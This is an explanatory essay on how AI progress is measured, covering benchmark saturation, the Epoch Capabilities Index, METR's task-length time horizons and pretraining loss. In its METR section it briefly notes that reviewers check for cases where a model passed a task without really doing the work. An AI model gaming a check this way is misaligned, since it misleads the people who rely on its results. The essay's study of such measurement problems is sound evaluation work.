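The early ARC scores come from Chollet and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) and the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). People could solve every environment in ARC-AGI-3 when it launched. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quoted the latest ARC-AGI-2 score in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), and his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives the ARC-AGI-3 score for Claude Fable 5.2. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) gives both FrontierMath scores. Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, revised Tier 4 between the dates of the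 two scores, so they are not from exactly the same test. It has since declared the tier saturated.

These tests were unusually hard. Their lifespans were not especially short, since Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

A model that gets the maximum score on a benchmark may be more capable than the benchmark can measure. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, up from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the harder ExploitGym, the same two models scored 42.4% and 30.3%. The gain was 12.1 points on ExploitGym and 21.5 points on ExploitBench, where a larger gain was impossible.

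Designers can keep a test useful for longer by adding harder levels. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a benchmark based on the card game Slay the Spire. Within six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty, which can no longer separate them. The hardest difficulty still can: GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% of runs and GPT-6 Astra 17%, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players.

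### The same test with two set-ups

A benchmark score also depends on the prompt, the number of attempts, the time allowed for reasoning, and the scaffold, which is the software that gives the model its tools and memory.

In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model with a verified score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3. It used a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models; on the standard set-up, it scored 70.3%, about 9 points below Claude Fable 5.2. Comparing Astra's adapted score with Fable's standard score would instead put Astra 21 points ahead.

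The same mistake can distort a comparison between generations by making the newer model look much worse. In September, OpenAI had reported 99.9% for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, and the gap between that score and the newer model's 70.3% probably comes from the set-up.

A standard set-up compares models under equal conditions, while an adapted one shows more of what a model can do with software that suits it. Measuring the pace of improvement requires the same kind of set-up throughout.

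The test can change as well as the set-up. On September 4, the day after GPT-6 Astra came out, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced a revision of its index that corrected answer keys and improved the grading. GPT-6 Astra had tied with GPT-5.6 Sol on the day Astra was released, but now led it by 4 points. The revision probably explains much of that change.

Scores from different versions of an index are not comparable. Claude Opus 5 topped the Artificial Analysis index at its launch in July 2026 with 61 points. Gemini 4 Carbon topped a later version in October with 59 (Linford, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon tops an AI index reshaped by hidden tests*). The lower top score doesn't mean that the best models had become worse.

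### Leaked questions and unreliable answers

A model may have seen a test's questions, or very similar ones, during training. GPT-6 Astra might have learned about old software flaws this way, so OpenAI also tested it on flaws from the previous three months. Epoch AI similarly had models play both Slay the Spire, a game that is almost a decade old, and its sequel, released in 2026. The best models did reasonably well on the sequel, so familiarity with the original is unlikely to explain all of their success.

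Another remedy is to keep the questions secret. Linford reports that the October version of the Artificial Analysis index hides 60% of its tests. Secrecy makes it harder to train a model on the questions, but also harder for outsiders to find mistakes in them.

A model can earn a valid high score and still be unreliable. Google researchers built *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) from 544 questions that are easy for people but that some model had gotten wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but they averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of each question.

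These models made occasional mistakes on much more than 3% of the questions, so requiring consistency lowered their scores. It would not have done so if they had always failed the same 3%. Occasional mistakes compound like the errors in long image prompts, so a model that is right 97% of the time gets five independent tries in a row right only 86% of the time. If a new generation were right 99% of the time, it would get all five right 95% of the time. An ordinary benchmark would show a gain of 2 points, but the new model would fail to get all five right about a third as often.

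Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped far less with these questions than with text, presumably because a model that has misread a picture will reason from the wrong facts. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure the best a model can do and obscure how poorly it can perform.

### Why steady progress looks like a spurt

Scores are a poor measure of pace even well below 100%. A typical benchmark has a few easy questions, many of medium difficulty and a few very hard ones. As a model's ability rises steadily, its score therefore rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The usual formula for this S-shaped curve is the logistic function:

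σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*x*)).

Here *x* is the model's ability minus the test's difficulty. The next table shows five successive models, each better than the last by the same amount.

| Model | Ability relative to the test (*x*) | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | 2% | |
| B | −2 | 12% | 10 |
| C | 0 | 50% | 38 |
| D | 2 | 88% | 38 |
| E | 4 | 98% | 10 |

Ability rose by 2 from each model to the next. But people who saw only some of the models would wrongly conclude that progress had almost quadrupled in speed (from A, B and C) or slowed just as sharply (from C, D and E).

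The formula can be reversed to estimate ability from a score *p*:

*x* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

On FrontierMath Tier 4, for example, The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports about 75% for GPT-5.5 and 88% for Fable 5. GPT-6 Astra later scored about 98%. If the test follows the curve, these scores correspond to abilities of 1.1, 2.0 and 3.9. GPT-6 Astra's gain over Fable 5 was then about twice as large in ability as Fable 5's gain over GPT-5.5, even though it was 10 points instead of 13.

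This correction becomes unreliable near the ends of the scale. On a test with 42 questions, one more right answer raises a model's score from 97.6% to 100%, where the formula gives an infinite ability. Comparing models that differ widely in ability requires several tests of different difficulty.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins tests of different difficulty on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method, which uses the same S-curve:

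score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)).

*C* is the model's capability, a single number that applies to every benchmark. *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model scores 50%. The slope *α* describes how quickly the score rises with capability. It is high when a benchmark's questions are about equally hard and low when they range from easy to very hard.

The slope largely determines how long a benchmark stays useful. Ho and colleagues estimate the capability of GPT-4 at 1.60, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The next table applies the formula to two imaginary benchmarks, both with a difficulty of 2.4.

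| | GPT-4 | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep benchmark (*α* = 4) | 4% | 22% | 73% |
| Shallow benchmark (*α* = 1) | 31% | 42% | 56% |

The steep benchmark separates these models better, but it will saturate sooner. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability was rising by about 0.55 units a year. At that rate, the best model would reach 95% on the steep benchmark about 11 months after GPT-5 and on the shallow one nearly five years after GPT-5.

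The method resembles the Bradley–Terry model that the arenas use, but it treats benchmarks as the opponents. It can therefore compare GPT-4 with a 2026 model even if they have no benchmark in common, as long as each shares benchmarks with models from the years between.

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own tests, which use consistent set-ups, and others from outside sources, which often don't. The researchers excluded models with three or fewer scores. They then used software to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the formula's predictions closest to the actual scores. The calculation didn't use release dates or computing power, so nothing in it forced newer models to score higher.

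The scores alone can't determine the scale, because adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling all of them while halving the slopes. The researchers therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1.

The public index instead sets its scale with two models, much as Celsius used the freezing and boiling points of water. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One unit in the paper is therefore worth about 24 ECI points, and 0.55 units a year is about 13 points. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a gain from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150, though this depends on whether the S-curve is the right shape.

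### How well the index predicts scores

The formula fits most of the data well, accounting for about 86% of the variation in scores with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. Dropping some benchmarks at random had little effect on the estimated rate of progress, which was mostly between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year across 100 such tests.

A simpler version, in which scores rise in a straight line between 0% and 100%, fits equally well, so the data don't show that the S-curve is the right shape. The choice of shape matters most for models near the top or bottom of a test.

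The largest errors show that a single number leaves out differences in what models are good at. Several Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, and worse on GeoBench, where models guess where a photo was taken. Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. In a separate analysis that Ho and colleagues cite, Epoch AI's Greg Burnham found that benchmark scores mostly reflect general capability plus a second factor, which he called "Claudiness". Models with a lot of it are strong at coding but weak at vision and math.

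Ho and colleagues also used the index to check whether developers were training their models for particular benchmarks. They calculated each model's capability first from benchmarks whose scores AI companies had published, then from benchmarks whose scores no company had published. Capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the first set, or less than three months of progress at the frontier. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences almost as large, so the difference could be due to chance. But the test used only about ten benchmarks of each kind and could easily have missed a moderate effect. Epoch AI says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, optimize more aggressively for benchmarks.

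### How the choice of models changes the answer

Even with a good scale, the measured pace depends on the models compared. The next table shows the pace from each of four earlier OpenAI models to GPT-5, calculated from the paper's estimates.

| Starting model | Released | Capability | Gain to GPT-5 | Years | Units per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.60 | 1.05 | 2.40 | 0.44 |
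| o1 | December 2024 | 2.28 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2.09 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 1.27 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.51 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.45 |

Progress to GPT-5 looks almost three times as fast when measured from GPT-4.5 as when measured from GPT-4. But GPT-4.5 was not at the frontier when it came out, because OpenAI had released o1, a more capable reasoning model, ten weeks earlier. GPT-5 was a reasoning model and GPT-4.5 was not, so measuring from GPT-4.5 counts an improvement that OpenAI had already made. Measuring from o1 or o3 gives a pace much closer to the one from GPT-4.

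Fitting a line through every model that set a record on release is better because the result doesn't depend on which two models are chosen. Ho and colleagues did this with data from 2023 onward and estimated 0.55 units a year, with a confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The estimate still depends on the period, as including earlier models lowered it to 0.42.

The yearly rate of improvement to GPT-5 depends on the starting model, and errors in the index are too small to explain the difference. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, GPT-4 scores 126 and GPT-4.5 scores 138. The gain to GPT-5 works out at 10 points a year from GPT-4 and 28 points a year from GPT-4.5. With the published uncertainty in the two older models' scores, the ranges are about 8 to 12 and 24 to 34, which don't overlap.

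Ho and colleagues use the index to estimate that capability rose by about 0.6 units from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and by 1.0 from GPT-4 to GPT-5, although many people found the second step less impressive. They suggest that the many releases in between, such as GPT-4o and o3, may have made GPT-5 feel less new. They warn that the data on early models are sparse, so the estimate for GPT-3 is unreliable.

### Current values

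The next table shows how frontier models' scores have changed since GPT-4. Epoch AI recalculates the whole index when it adds results, so a model's score can depend on the date it was retrieved.

| Model | ECI | Date of score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 126 | September 1, 2026 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130 (fixed) | September 1, 2026 |
| o1 | 143 | September 1, 2026 |
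| GPT-5 | 150 (fixed) | September 1, 2026 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 155 | September 1, 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162 | September 1, 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | October 23, 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | November 11, 2026 |

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report the latest record in *The Epoch Brief* and note that it is above the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra. In October, GPT-6 Astra had shared first place with Claude Opus 5.5, one point ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol and three points ahead of Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1.

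Small differences like these are weak evidence of which model is better. In the September data, Claude Fable 5 scored 162, but its 90% interval ran from 159 to 166. As on the arenas, scores can change even when the model doesn't. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Epoch AI first gave GPT-6 Astra 166 and Fable 5.1 164. By October 23, GPT-6 Astra's score had risen by 3 points and Fable 5.1's by 2. Comparing one model's new score with the other's old score would have overstated or understated the gap.

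New models also take the lead more often than they used to. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) called GPT-4's time at the top a record run. In the September data, it lasted almost a year, until Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 by a third of a point. Between November 2025 and June 2026, six models set new records. This is weak evidence of faster progress, because frequent small updates produce more records even if the overall pace is the same.

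### What one number leaves out

Because a model can lead on some skills and trail on others, Epoch AI publishes separate versions of the index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. In the scores Lee reported, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 2 points overall but trailed it 164 to 167 in software engineering. GPT-6 Astra's mathematics score of 170 was a record, and it means Astra did as well on math benchmarks as expected of a model with a general ECI of 170.

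The general index reflects some skills much more than others. Of the five benchmarks that Epoch AI ran itself for the original paper, three tested mathematics, one software engineering and one science. The outside benchmarks were more varied, but only one tested creative writing. Ho and colleagues acknowledge a likely bias toward areas such as mathematics and reasoning. A generation of models that improved mainly at writing would therefore gain little on the index.

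The choice and grouping of tests also affect the weights, because the method uses each benchmark's overall score, not the answers to individual questions. A benchmark split into two similar halves and entered as two tests would count about twice as much, even though the questions were the same.

Models within the same generation can also differ widely in ability. In the September data, GPT-5.5 Pro scores 162 and GPT-5.5 Instant, released 12 days later, scores 144. That 18-point gap is larger than the one between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and the Instant version scores below the original GPT-5. How much GPT-5.5 improved on GPT-5 therefore depends on which versions are compared.

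The index also leaves out price and speed. Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6 Astra tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on its index in September, at about 40% of the cost per task. Their scores are the same, though many users would prefer the cheaper model.

A high score also doesn't guarantee that a model can do a job. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including graphic design and research planning. Each model had its own workspace, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt without human help. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. The leading models did best at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse at designing informative experiments or interpreting results.

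In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the test with the two models that now topped the ECI. Neither met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees. Hong and colleagues give several reasons why models can do better on benchmarks than at real work. Designers often choose tasks that are easy to grade, and they set the difficulty to challenge current models rather than to match human performance. Developers may also train models for the tests.

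### No index for image generation

The ECI doesn't measure how well models generate images. A few of the benchmarks in the original paper, such as GeoBench, use pictures or video, but only to test whether a model understands them. GPT-4o's score of 129 therefore reflects none of the improvement in image generation that won Alexander's bet, and DALL-E 3 has no score.

The index requires scores between 0% and 100%, so Epoch AI leaves out tests that report Elo-style ratings. That excludes the arena ratings, which offer the longest comparison of image models.

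In principle, the same formula could join image benchmarks such as GenEval and GenOlympiad, since both report the share of images that pass. Researchers would need to run many old and new image models on overlapping sets of tests. They would also need scorers that don't drift as GenEval's did, because the formula assumes that a benchmark's difficulty stays constant.

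## Task length as a measure: METR's time horizons

A score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has no meaning outside the index. METR, which ran the trials with software developers, uses a more familiar unit, the time people need to do a task. A model's time horizon is how long a task takes people when the model has a given chance of completing it, usually 50%. METR's chart of horizons against release dates has become a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, according to *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*.

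### From timed tasks to one number

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025). The first suite had 170 tasks, drawn from two existing collections of software and research problems and from a new set of much shorter software tasks. The method only works if each model passes some tasks and fails others, so a suite that covers GPT-2 and current models must include both very short and very long tasks.

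METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR first pays software, machine learning or cybersecurity professionals, who average about five years of experience, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from quality checks. A model then attempts each task six times. Software scores the attempts, and reviewers check for cases where the model passed without really doing the work.

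METR then fits a logistic curve to the results:

*P*(success on a task of length *t*) = σ(*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)).

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The curve has the same S-shape as the ECI's, but a task's difficulty is based on how long people take to complete it instead of on models' scores.

To see how the fit works, suppose a model completes 80% of tasks that take people 15 minutes and 20% of tasks that take them four hours. The longer tasks are 16 times as long, which is four doublings, and the odds of success fall by a factor of 16, from 4:1 to 1:4. Each doubling therefore halves the odds, so *β* is ln 2, or 0.69.

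| Task length | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4:1 | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 2:1 | 67% |
| 1 hour | 1:1 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 1:2 | 33% |
| 4 hours | 1:4 | 20% |

The model's 50% horizon is one hour and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. METR's own fits use the results on every task.

According to *tdko's Shortform* (2025), posted on the forum LessWrong, METR originally estimated that GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. These two numbers determine the whole curve relating success rate to task length. The curve predicts that GPT-5 will complete 66% of one-hour tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks. Extended to 99% success, it gives a horizon of only about 30 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

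A 50% horizon describes a model's average success rate on tasks of that length, and its success rate on individual tasks can vary widely. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

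### How fast horizons double

The 2025 paper found that the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Whether this counts as acceleration depends on the scale. If a horizon goes from one hour to two and then to four, the second gain is twice the first in hours, but each gain is one doubling. METR plots horizons on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling is a straight line and acceleration means the doubling time gets shorter.

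METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* updated the estimates in January 2026. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total to 228 tasks. It re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the original 33 models, none from before 2023, so the long-run figure for version 1.1 still uses the old estimates for early models. The table gives doubling times, with confidence intervals where METR published them.

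| Period | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

In both versions, doubling times are shorter for more recent periods, though it is disputed whether horizon growth really sped up in 2024. The doubling times differ between versions because the new tasks lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for newer ones. The estimate for the original GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. The measured gain between the same two models therefore grew from 26-fold to 61-fold, which shortened the average doubling time over the 29 months between their releases from 187 days to 148.

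METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and therefore a slightly different trend. It also changed its testing software, which made a smaller difference. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software on the same tasks.

The changes also affected individual scores. In early January, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of the 2025 paper's authors, gave Claude Opus 4.5's horizon as 4 hours and 50 minutes. By the end of the month, the estimate was 5 hours and 20 minutes.

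### Running out of long tasks

Version 1.1 more than doubled the number of tasks estimated to take people at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31, and the times for the rest were estimates.

Even 31 tasks give an imprecise estimate. If they were all the same length and a model solved about half of them, the 95% interval for its success rate would be roughly 32% to 68%, because of chance in which tasks were chosen. With a curve as shallow as GPT-5's, the estimated horizon could then be off by a factor of about 2.4 in either direction. The uncertainty grows once a model solves most of the long tasks, because the 50% point then lies beyond the lengths that METR has tested well.

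Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra, who works at METR and had forecast slower progress, did not take the 12-hour figure literally. If time horizons double every 131 days, the interval spans about 16 months of progress, compared with about nine months for GPT-5's interval in version 1.1 of METR's estimates.

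*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* objects that METR's chart cut off the top of this interval, which hid the possibility that Opus 4.6 was far ahead of the trend. It also points out that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet was obviously better. This second objection is weaker, because METR's intervals allow for how much scores might change with an entirely new set of tasks, while these two models attempted many of the same ones. An unusually easy set would tend to raise both scores, so the difference between them is more certain than either score.

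When tasks are scarce, small choices in the analysis matter more. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from becoming too extreme. METR (2026) reports that the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier models. The correction therefore also changed the estimated rate of improvement.

*How to game the METR plot* argues that if a new model solves just one more task, the logistic curve almost guarantees that its horizon will continue the trend. The essay also suggests that an unusual mix of tasks at one length can affect a result. For instance, Anthropic's models may do poorly on tasks of two to four hours because the company avoids training them on cybersecurity. This is speculative, but if true, the horizon partly depends on which skills METR happened to test at each length.

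METR added a notice in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. It also had not published horizons for some important models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so its chart did not cover the whole frontier.

### Longer tasks and tasks that require judgment

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

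*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The same report gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, or about 110 days. This falls between version 1.1's figures for the periods since 2023 and since 2024, so it is not evidence of a further speedup. Comparing versions is also risky, as the GPT-4 and GPT-5 estimates showed.

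The open-ended tasks test skills that matter for automating AI research but are hard for software to score. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers judged. None was useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes coverage in MIT Technology Review. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

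METR rated models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". These ratings are ordinal, so they show improvement but can't give a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

Training may be one reason for the gap. Reinforcement learning works best where software can check an answer, as in coding and math. It is harder to use for skills such as choosing a research direction, where success is hard to define or slow to confirm. If training is the reason, horizons on automatically scored tasks could keep doubling while judgment improves more slowly.

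### Are all doublings equal?

For horizons to measure pace well, each doubling should represent a similar amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's curve assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it. Fithian instead estimated difficulty from the models' results, then fitted a spline (a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces) to show how difficulty varied with human time.

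The relationship between task length and difficulty for AI was close to a straight line for most lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks that took people half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that took two minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian's horizon estimates also did better when tested on data left out of the fit.

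An extreme case shows how this could distort a trend. Suppose that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all equally difficult, and that outside that range each doubling in length adds one unit of difficulty. A model series that gains one unit a year might start with a horizon of one minute. After a year it would reach the flat stretch, where its horizon could be anything from 2 to 30 minutes, and after another year it would reach one hour. Its horizon would have grown 60-fold in two years, but another 60-fold increase would take almost six years, even though the models kept improving at the same rate.

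The real curve isn't completely flat there, but the problem affects a period that people often cite. In version 1.1, GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet has one of 60 minutes, so most of the increase between them fell in the range where a smaller gain in ability was enough to double the horizon. Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots alongside horizons, especially as METR adds longer tasks, because the relationship may not stay straight at those lengths.

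Errors in the human times affect estimates of pace less than estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in those times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR's averages leave out, raised horizons by 28% to 47%. If all the times were off by as much as individuals typically differ, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3.

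An error that affects every task equally does not change the measured growth in horizons. If METR had underestimated every human time by half, horizons of one and four hours would become two and eight, still two doublings apart. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks, which would create an error that grows with task length. Their faster times would make long tasks look too short, and the true growth in horizons would then be faster than METR's estimate.

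### "Against the METR graph"

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that people treat the graph as a bellwether of AI progress although its design isn't good enough for that role. A reader replying on Transformer, which published the essay, objected to its claim that the graph "cannot be saved". The reader thought the graph clearly contained some information, and that critics should make concrete predictions about where its results will and won't apply.

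In its answers to common criticisms of its time horizons, METR acknowledges that the people it times are new to each task, like a new employee or a freelancer, and that someone who already knows the project would often be faster. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can do everything an experienced employee does in two hours. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Its tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring. It found that models did worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judged the whole result.

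METR defends the trend more firmly. It found similar exponential growth in other fields, though with longer or shorter horizons, and similar trends at 50% and 80% success. For models released up to March 2025, an exponential curve also fit much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would approach infinity at a finite date. This is good reason to think the growth is not limited to one set of tasks, but it doesn't show that performance on ordinary work grows at the same rate, since much of that work has no automatic test.

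### Real work inside OpenAI and Google

Company data offer a more direct check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with figures OpenAI and Google published on their own employees' use of AI. OpenAI's figures come from a post on research acceleration, and Google's come from the model card, or technical summary, for Gemini 4 Argon. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's real-work horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

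OpenAI reported that its models did worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, according to Newsroom America. That a gap exists is therefore well supported, but its size is much less certain, because Naam estimated the time horizons from the models' ECI scores instead of using horizons measured by METR.

The ratios also depend on the choice of model. When Naam uses the estimated frontier on September 1, 2026, instead of matching models, they rise to 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google. The frontier estimate is 26.7 hours at 80% success, so these ratios imply real-work horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

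That frontier estimate looks too high. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 5.5 times its 80% horizon. If the same ratio held in September, 26.7 hours at 80% would mean about 146 hours at 50%, or more than three working weeks. Yet the reported result for GPT-6 Astra, released two days later, was about one week. The matched comparison's gap of around 33 times is more plausible than one of 133. If it uses the same 12-minute figure for OpenAI, it implies a METR-style horizon of 6.6 hours at 80% and about 36 hours at 50%, close to a working week.

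The objections Naam considers include that the ECI might be the wrong basis for the comparison and that Anthropic might be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. The check above suggests that the choice of measure matters a great deal for the larger ratios. Anthropic has not released comparable figures, so Naam uses little of its data and the comparison covers only OpenAI and Google. Naam calls on Anthropic to release the figures.

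The third objection is that some real tasks may be impossible, perhaps because a necessary file is missing. If 15% of tasks were impossible, a model would have to complete 94% of the others to succeed on 80% overall. On GPT-5's curve, that would cut its 80% horizon from 25 minutes to less than 5, but its 50% horizon only from 137 minutes to 88. If more than 20% of tasks were impossible, no model could have an 80% horizon. Impossible tasks could therefore explain part of the gap even if the model were no worse at the tasks that can be done. Comparing 50% horizons would reduce this problem.

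Employees' familiarity with their projects could explain another part. If an employee needs 20 minutes for a task that would take a newcomer an hour, using the employee's time gives a model a much shorter horizon for the same success. METR's own experiments suggest that the messiness of real work probably matters too.

Naam's claim about growth matters more for measuring pace, because a constant gap would not change the doubling time. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's real-work horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly than the METR-style estimates. If it had doubled every 3.6 months, it would have slightly more than doubled in those four months.

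Four months is a short period, and the tasks may have changed during it. METR's tasks stay the same from one model to the next, but employees may give a better model harder work of the same length. The model's success rate would then rise less than its ability. OpenAI could test this by running its June model on the October tasks, much as Jahani and colleagues ran old prompts on a new image model.

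## Prediction error: what the laboratories' pretraining loss shows

Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen, before reinforcement learning teaches it to reason. Measuring it requires only new text, whereas benchmarks and time horizons need harder tasks as models improve. AI companies rarely share their loss figures, but in November 2026 OpenAI published a record going back to GPT-3.5, and Anthropic followed less than two weeks later. OpenAI's record shows a sudden speedup that broader measures of capability do not.

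### From probabilities to a score

A text model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it gives a probability to every token that could come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. For each token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, then average over the text:

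loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N).

Here *N* is the number of tokens. Suppose two models are given "The dog" and must predict the rest of "The dog chased the black cat."

| Next word | Older model's probability | −ln *p* | Newer model's probability | −ln *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chased | 10% | 2.30 | 20% | 1.61 |
| the | 80% | 0.22 | 90% | 0.11 |
| black | 5% | 3.00 | 5% | 3.00 |
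| cat | 50% | 0.69 | 80% | 0.22 |
| Average (loss) | | 1.55 | | 1.23 |

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so loss is also called log-perplexity. The older model's perplexity is 4.7, and the newer model's is 3.4. A perplexity of 4.7 means that the model's predictions were as uncertain, on average, as an even choice among 4.7 words.

Guessing scores about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, and models near that floor are hard to tell apart. Loss has no such floor, because doubling the probability of the right word lowers that word's contribution to the loss by 0.69, whether the probability goes from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 80%. Loss therefore improves even when the model would still have picked the wrong word.

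Loss doesn't saturate as a test does, either. It would reach zero only if the model predicted every token with certainty, which is impossible with real text. Nobody can be sure, for example, what name a programmer will give a variable. This unpredictability sets a lower limit on loss, and because nobody knows exactly where that limit is, the size of a gain is hard to interpret. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removes about a quarter of the avoidable error if the limit is 0.3, and about half if it is 0.6.

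### Same text, same tokens

Losses per token are comparable only if they come from the same text, split into tokens in the same way. *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* (O'Shei, 2026) points out that equally capable models can have very different losses if their tokenizers, the software that splits text into tokens, use different vocabularies. Suppose two models each give a word a 25% chance. If the first treats the word as one token, its loss is 1.39. If the second splits it into two tokens, each with a 50% chance, its loss per token is only 0.69. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens avoids this problem.

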